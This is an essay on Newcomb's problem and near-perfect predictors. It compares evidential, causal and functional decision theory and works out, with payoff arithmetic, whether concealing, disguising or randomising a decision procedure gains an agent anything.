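# Is there any point in hiding one's decision procedure from a near-perfect predictor?

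## Newcomb's problem, deterrence and the terms of the question

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she does not know what will come of each option. Game theory covers cases where the result also depends on what other agents choose. In most work in both fields, agents can only guess at one another's choices. Since the late 1960s, however, philosophers have written a good deal about an agent who faces a Predictor, which forecasts her choice before she makes it, almost never errs, and acts on the forecast. One question is whether the agent gains anything by hiding, disguising, randomising or changing the way she decides.

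Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, gives a simple case of blackmail. A man has committed an indiscretion, and a woman who has found out is thinking of demanding hush money. If she asks and he exposes her, his secret comes out too and both of them suffer. Once she has asked, he is therefore better off paying, and she asks because she knows this. If she had expected him to expose her however much it hurt him, she would have left him alone. Schwarz assumes that she predicts such reactions very reliably, though not infallibly.

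Suppose the man is the sort who pays. He could try to hide from her how he makes up his mind (concealment), or pretend to be stubborn so that she forecasts wrongly (disguise). He could also resolve to toss a coin when the demand arrives, or try to become really stubborn before she studies his character. These are all ways of handling his decision procedure, meaning the whole process by which he chooses, including any use of chance. Whether any of them helps depends on what she bases her forecast on and what she does with it.

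### Newcomb's problem

Most philosophical work on Predictors starts from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb thought up in 1960. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party and wrote about it in his dissertation. In a later article, *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), Nozick asks the reader to imagine a being that has often predicted the choices of the reader and of other people, and that has never, as far as the reader knows, been wrong about the reader's.

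The agent stands before two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The Predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. She knows all of this except the forecast.

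| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **She takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **She takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes compares the two rows within each column. Whatever the Predictor forecast, the agent ends up $1,000 better off with both boxes, and nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque one. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds an imaginary friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would leave the agent richer. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty, so the agent knows the advice without waiting for it.

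One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, while nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. Many of the readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) about the puzzle made a related objection to the dominance argument: it assumes that the million is equally probable whichever choice the agent makes, which is false if the Predictor is reliable. Two-boxers reply that the one-boxers were rich before they chose. As the textbook observes, people who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but buying the more expensive ticket makes nobody rich. Philosophers remain divided, with 39 percent of the professionals who answered the question in the 2020 PhilPapers survey favouring two boxes and 31 percent favouring one.

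The conflict needs some care in the set-up, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists what it requires. The Predictor belongs to the physical world and does not see the future directly. Nobody can change the contents after the forecast, and the agent then has ample time to think again. She plays once, so she has no reputation to look after. The Predictor is as good with people who take one box as with people who take both. If *q* stands for its accuracy, the probability that the forecast is right given the choice the agent actually makes, then

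P(forecast one box | she takes one) = P(forecast both | she takes both) = *q*.

Neal also requires that nothing the agent knows about herself should change her own estimate of *q*. An agent who believed she had hidden something important from the Predictor would normally expect it to predict her choice less accurately than it predicts other people's, so she would no longer be facing Newcomb's problem as Neal defines it.

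### Three theories of choice

Under the main theories of rational choice, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The theories differ over which probabilities to use.

Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each state of the world given that the agent performs the act. For an act A and possible states S₁, S₂ and so on, where U is the value the agent places on the outcome,

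EV(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(A and Sᵢ).

Evidential decision theory rates an act highly if learning that one had performed it would be good news. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use a Predictor that is right 99 percent of the time. By this measure, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, while two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. The theory therefore recommends taking one box, and with these payoffs it does so at any accuracy above 50.05 percent.

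Causal decision theory counts only what the act can bring about. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* credits to the philosopher David Lewis, the agent considers the various ways in which the things she cares about might depend on her act, K₁, K₂ and so on. She has no influence over which of these holds, and so she gives them the same probabilities whichever act she is assessing:

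EV(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) × U(A and Kᵢ).

In Newcomb's problem, let *p* be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Under causal decision theory, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *p* and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is, so the theory recommends taking both boxes. Its defenders grant that two-boxers usually end up with less money, but answer that the problem rewards irrationality. Neal, who sides with causal decision theory, makes one exception. He argues that nearly perfect forecasts could only come from a Predictor that simulates the agent's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the agent cannot tell whether she is the simulation. The simulation's choice does affect whether the money goes in, so causal decision theory then recommends taking only the opaque box.

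Yudkowsky and Soares set out a newer theory, functional decision theory, at length, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented it in a philosophy journal. An agent who follows it treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result. When she imagines a different output, she also imagines a difference in everything that depends on it, including an accurate forecast made yesterday. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the Predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither causes the other's answer to 6288 + 1048, but if both work properly, their answers must match. So the agent again compares $990,000 with $11,000, and takes one box.

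So far, functional decision theory resembles evidential decision theory, but they differ when a correlation involves no prediction. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Under evidential theory, at least in its simplest form, the agent should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Under functional theory, she can smoke, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning and its presence doesn't depend on her decision function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that working out in general which things depend on that output is perhaps functional theory's largest open problem.

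### Judging an act and judging a policy

Part of the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about whether to evaluate an agent's act or her policy. Evaluating the act means taking her situation as it stands when she chooses. Her policy is what she would do in each situation she might face, regardless of how she decides. If someone can predict her policy, it can affect which situations she faces.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the gap with a problem from Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver offers her a lift to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the promise but detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once she is safe, paying brings her nothing, so under both causal and evidential decision theory she should keep the money. If the driver reads honest and dishonest promises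 equally well, a traveller who would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990. A traveller who would not pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Paying is therefore the better policy, even though it looks like a waste of $1,000 at the time.

Causal decision theorists can accept the arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the forecast, even though taking one box is itself irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that an agent who follows causal decision theory would gladly bind herself to one box if she could do so before the forecast. Such a commitment fixes one's later conduct in advance, so that one will not depart from it even when doing so would be advantageous. The theories disagree about an agent who faces the boxes without having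 made a commitment. Schwarz holds that a victim who can escape ruin by making a one-time payment of one dollar to a blackmailer should obviously pay. Yudkowsky and Soares would have him refuse, because people who refuse seldom receive the demand. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

The theories agree on much of the question about hiding. An agent who wants to hide something from the Predictor has to do so before it makes its forecast, and at that stage the causal theorist too can count the effect on the forecast as a consequence of what she does. The theories disagree about changing one's mind after the forecast.

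### Leaders, followers and threats

Game theorists describe an agent whose strategy another party can see as the leader in a leader-follower game. The leader fixes a strategy, and the follower observes it and responds. For example, a firm builds a large factory, and a rival who sees it stays out of the market. The roles depend on who has information about the other's strategy, rather than on who acts first. In Newcomb's problem, the Predictor fills the boxes before the agent does anything, but it is the follower because it responds to her choice. A sufficiently good forecast therefore puts the agent in something like the leader's position, whether or not she has announced anything or wants to be there.

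A strategy may include chance. A footballer who shoots a penalty left or right with probability one half each is playing a mixed strategy. The odds differ from the draw, which is the side that comes up on this occasion. A goalkeeper who knows only the exact odds still has to guess, but one who could forecast the draw would dive the right way every time, and the footballer would gain nothing by randomising.

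A deterrent threat is a declared intention to answer an unwelcome act with a punishment that also hurts the one who carries it out. A government might promise to meet any invasion with a war that would ruin both countries. If the invasion comes anyway, the threat has failed, and the war only adds to the damage. The would-be attacker can see this and may doubt that the punishment would follow. An agent that would carry it out is a retaliator, whether because of a commitment, a theory of rationality or spite. Schwarz notes that a follower of causal decision theory with a vengeful streak also escapes blackmail, since to such a person revenge is worth the harm it does them. In ordinary deterrence the attacker has to guess whether it faces a retaliator, and the defender has to guess how much the attacker will risk. A Predictor in the attacker's place would hardly need to guess whether the defender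 would retaliate.

These cases differ in what the other side can predict. It may predict the agent's choice, only the probabilities behind that choice, or what the agent would do in situations that never arise, such as an attack that the prediction prevents. The cases also differ in whether the other side follows a fixed rule, as a Predictor does when it fills a box, or picks whatever response suits it best, and in whether a correct prediction helps or hurts the agent.

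| Agent | What the other side forecasts | Response to a correct forecast | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | Her choice of boxes | Puts in the million | Gains: $1,000,000 instead of $0 |
| Two-boxer | Her choice of boxes | Leaves the box empty | Loses: $1,000 instead of $1,001,000 |
| Penalty taker | The side of the shot | Dives that way | Loses: a likely save |
| Blackmail victim who would pay | His reaction to a demand | Makes the demand | Loses: the hush money |
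| Retaliator | Its reaction to an attack | Holds back | Gains: no attack |

In Newcomb's problem, only the two-boxer has a motive to hide her decision procedure. If she could make the Predictor mistake her for a one-boxer, she would gain $1,000,000.

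## What counts as near-perfect prediction

Whether a two-boxer could pass for a one-boxer depends on how the Predictor makes its forecasts and how often they are right. A Predictor that cannot tell the two apart may still have a record that sounds nearly perfect.

### Accuracy for each choice

Evidential decision theory favours one box long before forecasts become nearly perfect. Since a two-boxer finds the million only when the forecast was wrong, one-boxing has the higher conditional expected value when

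*q* × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000,

which simplifies to *q* > 0.5005. A Predictor slightly better than a coin is enough. The threshold depends on the ratio between the prizes. If the opaque box could hold only ten times as much as the transparent one, it would be 0.55.

Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 60 percent. Neal thinks many people would take one, and he notes that later writers often assume an accuracy of only 90 percent. Higher accuracy still matters because it makes it harder for an agent to believe she is an exception. If the Predictor is right about 90 percent of people, she can persuade herself that some unusual trait puts her among the other 10 percent. At 99.99 percent, she would have to believe she was the one person in ten thousand whom the Predictor gets wrong.

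The accuracy may also differ between the two choices. Let *q*₁ be the accuracy with people who take one box and *q*₂ the accuracy with people who take both. One-boxing has the higher conditional expected value when the average of *q*₁ and *q*₂ exceeds 0.5005. A Predictor with *q*₁ = 0.2 and *q*₂ = 0.9 meets this condition, since one-boxers get the million 20 percent of the time and two-boxers get it 10 percent of the time. Neal wonders whether followers of evidential theory would really give up a certain $1,000 in this case.

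Overall accuracy, the share of all forecasts that are right, can completely mask such differences. Suppose that 99 percent of people take one box and the Predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody. It is right 99 percent of the time, yet *q*₁ is 1 and *q*₂ is 0. The opaque box is always full, every two-boxer leaves with $1,001,000, and nobody has a reason to hide how they decide. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that a Predictor described only as highly accurate might be of this sort, so the problem has no definite solution. Neal replies that the description should refer to the Predictor's skill, and so to its accuracy given each choice. When the philosopher Robert Stalnaker first heard of the problem, he thought that almost everyone would take both boxes, so a Predictor could be right about 90 percent of the time by always forecasting two-boxing. He was wrong about how people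 choose, but such a Predictor would need no insight into anyone.

A predictor's record should therefore convince the agent only if it covers many one-boxers and many two-boxers. If it covers only a hundred one-boxers who all found the million, a would-be two-boxer learns nothing from it about how well the Predictor identifies people like her. Schlesinger (1977), in *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices*, goes further and denies that any evidence could establish the Predictor's proficiency. That is hard to accept for moderate accuracy, since a count of right and wrong predictions for each choice is ordinary evidence.

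The Predictor cannot set its accuracy by itself. If it is right more than half the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, choices and forecasts must be correlated. If an agent took both boxes with probability three-quarters, whatever the forecast, even a Predictor that knew this probability would sometimes be wrong. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, conclude that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. One-boxers take the Predictor's accuracy as fixed, while two-boxers take it as fixed that the agent can choose independently of the forecast. These assumptions conflict at almost any error rate, so Wolpert and Benford call perfect prediction a red herring.

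Neal objects that two-boxers need only deny that the choice causes the forecast, since the two can be correlated without causation. This seems a fair defence of causal decision theory. But *q* still depends on both the Predictor and the people it faces, and an agent who could break the correlation in her own case would lower *q*.

### Statistics about similar people

A Predictor might rely on statistics about people who resemble the agent, examine the agent herself, or simulate her reasoning. Neal describes a statistical Predictor that could exist today. It sorts people into groups by facts such as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course, so four yes-or-no facts give sixteen groups.

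The Predictor needs to know how common one-boxing is in each group, and Neal suggests that it find out by deceit. It tells a sample of people that they face a Predictor of a certain accuracy, perhaps bribes others to vouch for the claim, and observes what they choose. If the results don't allow it to predict that accurately, it tries again on new people with a lower figure, until the accuracy it claims matches the accuracy it can achieve. It can then tell participants its true accuracy.

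Suppose 80 percent of people belong to a group in which 5 percent take one box, and 20 percent belong to a group in which 55 percent do. If a Predictor forecasts the more common choice in each group, it correctly predicts about 73 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent of two-boxers. If it instead forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 14 percent of the larger one, it correctly predicts about 77 percent of both one-boxers and two-boxers.

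There is some evidence that people are predictable to roughly this degree. In a 1992 experiment that Neal discusses, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky falsely told 40 people that a computer program had analysed their choices in earlier games and predicted whether they would take one box or two. Sixty-five percent took one box. The experimenters afterwards found a simple rule, based on the earlier choices, that would have correctly identified 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. They had fitted the rule to the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse with others. The stakes were also only about a dollar.

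The participants must not know too much about the Predictor's method. If an agent knows her group and the Predictor's rule for that group, she can work out the chance that the box is full before she chooses, and she learns nothing more from her choice. Neal takes an example from a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, apparently written to mock two-boxers. An oracle on a game show asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant says yes, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. But she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she could infer that the opaque box was empty and that $1,000 was the most she could get.

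What an agent knows about herself can also make the Predictor's overall accuracy unreliable in her case. In one of Neal's examples, a Predictor with an overall accuracy of 0.7 uses two groups, which contain 80 and 20 percent of the population. An agent who knows only that she belongs to the smaller group should estimate its accuracy with her at about 0.63. She might also think of an argument for two boxes that seems new to her, and doubt that her group's statistics apply to her at all. A Predictor can reduce such doubts by keeping its groups secret or making them narrow.

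Neal believes that an agent who faces a statistical Predictor should take both boxes. To support this, he imagines a Predictor that makes one forecast for an entire population. It fills everyone's opaque box if most people take one box and nobody's if most take both. The participants know that, say, 80 percent of them will choose the same way, but not which way. Each treats her own choice as a sign of what most people do, so two-boxers expect to find nothing in the opaque box. Yet whichever way the majority goes, every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer, so the usual objection that two-boxers end up poorer doesn't apply here.

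Neal thinks forecasts by group differ from this case mainly in having more complicated causes. A one-boxer can answer that the difference matters, since one-boxers do leave richer on average once the Predictor distinguishes between groups. The philosopher Arif Ahmed also replies that an agent who learns the hidden cause of her choice then faces a new problem, so taking two boxes could be right for her afterwards even if taking one was right before. Neal's argument will probably not persuade many one-boxers. His Predictor never examines the agent's deliberation, so it will miss any change of mind that her group membership does not reveal.

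### Inspecting the agent

A Predictor that scans the agent's brain before she sees the boxes could in principle do better, but she still has time to think between the scan and her choice. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, criticises an account by Burgess, who defends two-boxing. In that account, the state of the agent's brain during the scan causes both the forecast and, later, her decision, and she can influence the forecast by committing to one box before the scan.

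Slezak takes this as an attempt to outwit the Predictor by separating the commitment from the actual choice. He calls it futile because a reliable Predictor would anticipate the manoeuvre. He compares the agent to the servant in Somerset Maugham's story who meets Death in Baghdad and flees to Samarra, where Death had an appointment with him that night.

Slezak concludes that Newcomb's problem is incoherent and has no right answer. He argues that the only brain state that matters is the one at the moment of decision, which comes too late to cause the forecast. That conclusion seems too strong if the Predictor only has to be right most of the time. A scan can detect many of the causes of a decision without detecting the decision itself, and its accuracy then depends on how much can happen in the time between the scan and the decision. Slezak later suggested eliminating most of that time by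 using brain recordings, which can detect a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. Neal finds this ridiculous because it leaves less than half a second between the forecast and the choice.

### Simulating the agent's thoughts

If the agent has time to think after the scan, the Predictor has to work out what she will think. Neal holds that only a simulation could do this with an accuracy of, say, 0.9999, because her choice might depend on small events, such as whether an old memory comes to mind or her pencil breaks during a calculation. Statistics about earlier participants cannot make full use of the details of her brain, because none of them had a brain quite like hers. The simulation would also have to include the room she sits in.

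If the world obeyed classical physics, the Predictor could measure a person as precisely as it liked. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and nobody knows whether a less exact copy would make the same choices. Neal suspects that for some people it often would not. An artificial intelligence on an ordinary digital computer would be much easier to predict, because a Predictor could copy it exactly and run the copy in the same artificial surroundings on a faster machine. Neal treats this as a separate case, since Newcomb's problem concerns human beings.

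Neal's case for one-boxing under causal decision theory rests on a functionalist view of consciousness, on which a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is conscious too. An agent who cannot tell which of the two she is gives each a probability of one half. If she is the person, taking one box rather than two costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, "taking" one box puts $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. The expected gain from one-boxing is

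½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

The Predictor's accuracy is not used in this calculation. It matters only because very high accuracy is the agent's reason for thinking that the Predictor uses a simulation.

The argument also hardly depends on the agent thinking she is equally likely to be the person or the simulation. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff as long as she puts the probability that she is the simulation above 1 in 1,001. The argument depends more on what the simulation is like. If the agent would not care what happened to the person if she were the simulation, causal decision theory would recommend taking both boxes. Neal accepts this but finds such indifference bizarre. He also accepts that if the simulation had no experiences, the agent would know she was not the simulation and should treat its prediction like one based on statistics. So the recommendation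 to take one box depends on a disputed theory of consciousness as well as a theory of choice.

The claim that near-perfect accuracy requires a detailed simulation is also doubtful, because some people are easy to predict. Someone who has defended two-boxing in print for thirty years will almost certainly take both boxes. If most participants had such firm views, a questionnaire could be enough to predict the choices of 99 percent of them correctly. Neal can answer that if a participant with a firm view suspects the predictor used a questionnaire, she can infer what is in the box, so she no longer faces Newcomb's problem as he defines it.

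A harder case for him is a Predictor that analyses the agent's reasoning without reproducing it. Anyone who knows arithmetic can predict what a working calculator will display without modelling its circuits. A Predictor with a good enough theory of human reasoning might likewise ignore details, such as memories and broken pencils, that would make no difference to the outcome. Nobody knows whether human decisions allow such shortcuts. If they do, a Predictor could be nearly perfect without running a conscious simulation, and causal decision theory would again recommend taking both boxes.

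### What the Predictor knows and the agent does not

Any Predictor, however it works, can predict the agent better than she can predict herself only if it knows something she doesn't. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, analyses a Predictor that has all the agent's information and possibly more. Hoang separates the part of the agent that estimates probabilities from the part that decides, and assumes the estimating part is never certain what the deciding part will do.

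Let *p* be the agent's own probability that she will take one box. The Predictor uses its extra data to arrive at a probability ω, and then fills the opaque box with probability ω. The agent does not know ω. She expects it to equal *p* on average, because if she expected the extra data to point one way, she would already have adjusted *p*. Its variance, σ², measures how far she expects the extra data to move the Predictor from her own estimate. Hoang shows that

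P(box full | she takes one) = *p* + σ²/*p*,

P(box full | she takes both) = *p* − σ²/(1 − *p*).

The difference between them is σ²/(*p*(1 − *p*)). If *r* is the small prize and *R* the large one, one-boxing has at least as high a conditional expected value when

*r*/*R* ≤ σ²/(*p*(1 − *p*)).

If the agent thinks that the Predictor knows no more than she does, σ² is zero and she should take both boxes. If she thinks that the extra data would make it almost certain which choice she will make, the right-hand side is close to 1 and she should take one box. With the usual prizes, the right-hand side only has to reach 0.001 to favor taking one box. For an agent who thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, that requires a standard deviation in ω of about 1.6 percentage points. This condition is equivalent to the 0.5005 threshold, because the difference between Hoang's two probabilities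 equals *q*₁ + *q*₂ − 1.

Hoang's formula gives a causal decision theorist no reason to take one box, because it compares conditional expected values. It also assumes that the Predictor knows everything the agent knows, which is false if the agent has concealed something relevant. Hoang expects that two-boxing will look better the more the agent knows relative to the Predictor, but does not prove it.

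### Doing the opposite

An agent who knew the forecast could decide to prove it wrong. Neal mentions a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A participant might take both boxes if she sees the million and only the empty one if she doesn't, which would make any forecast about her wrong. In the standard problem she cannot see the forecast, but she might try to work it out from what she knows of the Predictor's method.

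In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), Scriven argued that some choices are unpredictable in principle. He imagined a person whose main aim is to do the opposite of whatever the Predictor forecasts. If she has the same data and calculating ability as the Predictor, she can repeat its reasoning, find out what it forecast and do the other thing. The philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson answered him the following year in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. As they describe it, Scriven's argument does not rely on chance in physics or on any limit to the Predictor's knowledge or calculating power, and it would also apply to a suitable robot.

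Scriven assumed that the Predictor and the chooser could both have enough capacity to finish their calculations. Lewis and Richardson objected that this may not be possible, even if either could finish with a large enough advantage over the other. The Predictor has to follow the chooser's reasoning, which includes her attempt to reconstruct the forecast, and for that she has to follow the Predictor's reasoning, including its model of her, so each has to calculate more whenever the other does.

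The theory of computation supports a limited version of Scriven's argument. For any prediction program that always reaches an answer, a programmer could write an agent that runs the program on itself and then does the opposite. Wolpert and Benford cite a related proof that every prediction algorithm fails on at least one task. But the contrary agent has to run the whole program before it acts, so it takes longer than the program it defeats. A different Predictor with more computing power could run that agent to the end and forecast it correctly. So no Predictor can forecast every agent, but for any agent that reaches its choice by a finite calculation, some Predictor could get it right.

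Rummens and Cuypers distinguish prediction by an observer outside the physical universe from prediction by a system embedded in it. Even if the laws of nature determine every choice, only the outside observer can be sure that its forecast will not help cause the choice. A Predictor inside the world has to keep the forecast from the agent and prevent her from working it out, which she might do if she had its program, its measurements of her and enough time in front of the boxes. A near-perfect Predictor may therefore need secrecy more than the agent does.

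The Predictor can also use the contrarian's trick against her. In Hoang's example, an agent chooses among *n* closed boxes, and the Predictor knows what probability she assigns to choosing each one. It puts the prize in a box that she thinks she has at most a 1/*n* chance of choosing. However she decides, she must then think she has at least a 1 − 1/*n* chance of choosing wrongly.

In Newcomb's problem, being hard to predict does not guarantee that the predictor's mistakes will favour the agent. If she works out that the opaque box is full, she can prove the prediction wrong by taking both boxes, and she collects $1,001,000. If she works out that it is empty and takes it alone to defy the prediction, she gets nothing.

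## The argument that hiding the procedure achieves nothing

A two-boxer would gain $1,000,000 if the Predictor took her for a one-boxer. There is a simple argument, though, that she gets nowhere by hiding how she decides. It has two premises:

1. The payoff premise: an agent's payoff depends on her decision procedure only through her choice and the forecast.
2. The accuracy premise: the forecast is equally accurate whether or not she hides the procedure.

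For either choice, her expected payoff is

*q* × (payoff if the forecast is right) + (1 − *q*) × (payoff if the forecast is wrong).

If the payoff premise is true, an open agent and a secretive one who make the same choice have the same two possible payoffs. If the accuracy premise is also true, they face the same *q*. At an accuracy of 0.99, a one-boxer then expects $990,000 and a two-boxer $11,000, regardless of how much either has hidden.

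The Predictor's accuracy has to stay the same for each choice separately, because hiding could make it less accurate about two-boxers and more accurate about one-boxers without changing its overall accuracy. Causal decision theorists can accept the argument too, as long as the agent hides her procedure before the forecast.

### Other ways the procedure can affect the payoff

Neal defines Newcomb's problem so that the payoff premise is very nearly true. His participants care only about the money they take home from a single episode. They have no wish to help or harm the Predictor or one another, and the Predictor's examination does not harm them. Few real encounters are so self-contained. If an agent explains openly how she decides, a blackmailer may overhear her, or she may later meet another Predictor that follows a different rule. Secrecy could then benefit her even if it made no difference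 to the boxes. It could also harm her if friends or business partners begin to wonder what she is hiding.

Hiding also takes effort, which is wasted if the accuracy premise is true. If the premise is false, it can be worth spending quite a lot on hiding, because the opaque box may hold so much. A two-boxer who pays $1,000 to hide her procedure breaks even if this raises the probability of a full box by 0.1 percentage points.

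The payoff premise also fails if the Predictor responds to the procedure itself. Nozick stipulated in a note to his 1969 article that the Predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who chooses at random. Someone who reasons her way to taking one box may then find a million dollars, while someone who takes one box because of a coin toss finds nothing. Neal sees no motive for this rule and compares it to punishing anyone whose deliberations involve logarithms. The comparison seems a little unfair, since a Predictor that cannot forecast a coin toss has a reason to discourage people from using one. But under Nozick's rule, an agent who tosses a coin would want to hide that she did, even if the toss led her to take one box.

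### Whether the forecast stays accurate

Slezak thinks it is futile to try to outwit the Predictor, but he in effect assumes the accuracy premise by treating the Predictor's reliability as part of the story. An agent who actually met a Predictor would have to judge it by its record, and most of the people in that record may have hidden nothing. Its success with them would be weak evidence that it could predict her if she had refused to answer its questions. To support the premise, the record would have to include many people who hid as much as she had.

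Without such a record, she has to ask what the forecasts are based on. A Predictor that uses a questionnaire depends on honest answers. One that uses birthplace and brain volume is unaffected if she hides her opinions on decision theory. A Predictor that simulates her has to measure both her and the room where she will deliberate, and Neal adds that it must isolate that room from the outside world. If it can do all this, the simulated person has the same secrets as the real one and the same plan for keeping them, so secrecy gains her nothing. But if she can block the measurements, it cannot simulate her. The accuracy premise is therefore plausible if the Predictor can get its information without her cooperation, and doubtful otherwise.

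She may also not know what to hide. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a Predictor is right 80 percent of the time. The two groups differ in religion, reading and diet, among many other things, and the participants don't know which differences the Predictor uses. It may have church membership lists, library records or everyone's bowling scores, or it may run restaurants and know who eats what. A woman who kept her library books secret would achieve nothing if the Predictor used bowling scores.

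*Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) treats the agent's ignorance of the factors behind the forecast as essential to Newcomb's problem, since an agent who knew them could falsify the forecast. The paper proposes a quantum version of the problem in which these factors are hidden variables, unobservable quantities that determine measurement outcomes on some interpretations of quantum mechanics. The agent cannot discover them even in principle, so she could hardly try to conceal them. With an ordinary Predictor, she might know that it looks at library records but not which books point to one-boxing. She then could not work out the forecast, but she could still try to hide her records.

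Agents always have some private information, whether or not they try to hide it, and Neal calculates how much it should affect their estimate of the Predictor's accuracy. In one set of examples, the Predictor divides people into two groups of equal size and is right 70 percent of the time. The agent also knows of a second division, which the Predictor ignores, and knows which side of it she is on. At first she has no idea which groups tend to take one box. If the second division splits the population evenly, she should still estimate that the Predictor is 70 percent accurate in her case. If only 40 percent of people are on her side of it, her estimate should be about 66 percent, and if only 20 percent are, about 56 percent.

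An unusual trait that the Predictor ignores therefore makes its prediction of her choice less reliable, but still better than chance. At an accuracy of 0.562, Neal's unrounded figure for the smallest group, a one-boxer expects $562,000 and a two-boxer $439,000, compared with $700,000 and $301,000 at an accuracy of 0.7. The trait lowers her expected payoff by $138,000 if she takes one box and raises it by the same amount if she takes both, but one-boxers still expect more, so evidential decision theory still recommends taking one box.

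### When the Predictor notices

The Predictor may notice that the agent is hiding something and treat that as evidence, much as an opponent in deterrence can treat silence as evidence. Two-boxers gain from the Predictor's mistakes and one-boxers lose from them, so two-boxers have more reason to hide. Suppose that one-boxers and two-boxers are equally common, and that 20 percent of two-boxers but only 1 percent of one-boxers refuse the examination. About 95 percent of those who refuse are then two-boxers. A Predictor that knows these figures can leave the box empty for everyone who refuses and be right in about 95 percent of those cases, without learning anything else.

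If the Predictor infers that anyone who refuses to be examined is a two-boxer, a two-boxer does worse by refusing. A Predictor that examined her with 99 percent accuracy would have a 1 percent chance of mistaking her for a one-boxer, so her expected winnings would be $11,000. If she refuses, she gets only $1,000. The rare one-boxer who refuses on principle gets nothing. The Predictor cannot make this inference if it fails to notice the hiding, or if one-boxers value their privacy enough to refuse as often as two-boxers do.

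### What concealment and disguise are worth

If hiding can change the Predictor's accuracy, the value of hiding depends on how much it changes the probability that the opaque box is full. The figures below are arithmetic on the standard prizes and do not come from the literature. They assume that the Predictor is right 99 percent of the time about anyone who hides nothing, and that a failed disguise leaves the opaque box empty.

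| Agent | Probability that the opaque box is full | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer who hides nothing | 0.99 | $990,000 |
| One-boxer whose concealment reduces the Predictor to a coin toss | 0.5 | $500,000 |
| Two-boxer who hides nothing | 0.01 | $11,000 |
| Two-boxer whose concealment gives her away | 0 | $1,000 |
| Two-boxer whose concealment reduces the Predictor to a coin toss | 0.5 | $501,000 |
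| Two-boxer whose disguise succeeds with probability *d* | *d* | $1,000 + *d* × $1,000,000 |

A two-boxer who can hide her procedure well enough that the Predictor does no better than a coin toss raises her expected winnings by $490,000. She still expects $489,000 less than a one-boxer who hides nothing. The same concealment would lower a one-boxer's expected winnings by $490,000.

A Predictor that knows nothing about a particular agent can still base its prediction on what most people do, instead of tossing a coin. If it knows that most people take one box, it will predict that she does too, and she will get $1,001,000 by taking both. If it knows that most people take both, it will leave the opaque box empty, and she will get only $1,000 by taking both. An agent who hides her procedure denies the Predictor information about her, but she has no control over what it assumes instead.

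In a disguise, she supplies false information in order to control what it assumes. This can earn her more than a coin toss would, but the disguise has to be extremely good. For a two-boxer to do better than an open one-boxer, we need

1,000 + *d* × 1,000,000 > 990,000,

so *d* must exceed 0.989. A disguise that works half the time is worth no more than concealment that leaves the Predictor tossing a coin. One that works nine times out of ten brings in $901,000, which is $89,000 less than she could expect by honestly taking one box.

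More generally, *d* must exceed *q* − 0.001, where *q* is the Predictor's accuracy with open one-boxers, so the disguise has to be better when the Predictor is better at recognising one-boxers. If the Predictor is right about open one-boxers 99 percent of the time, it must be wrong about the disguised agent more than 98.9 percent of the time. An agent who believes that she has such a disguise can hardly also believe that the Predictor is nearly perfect with people like her.

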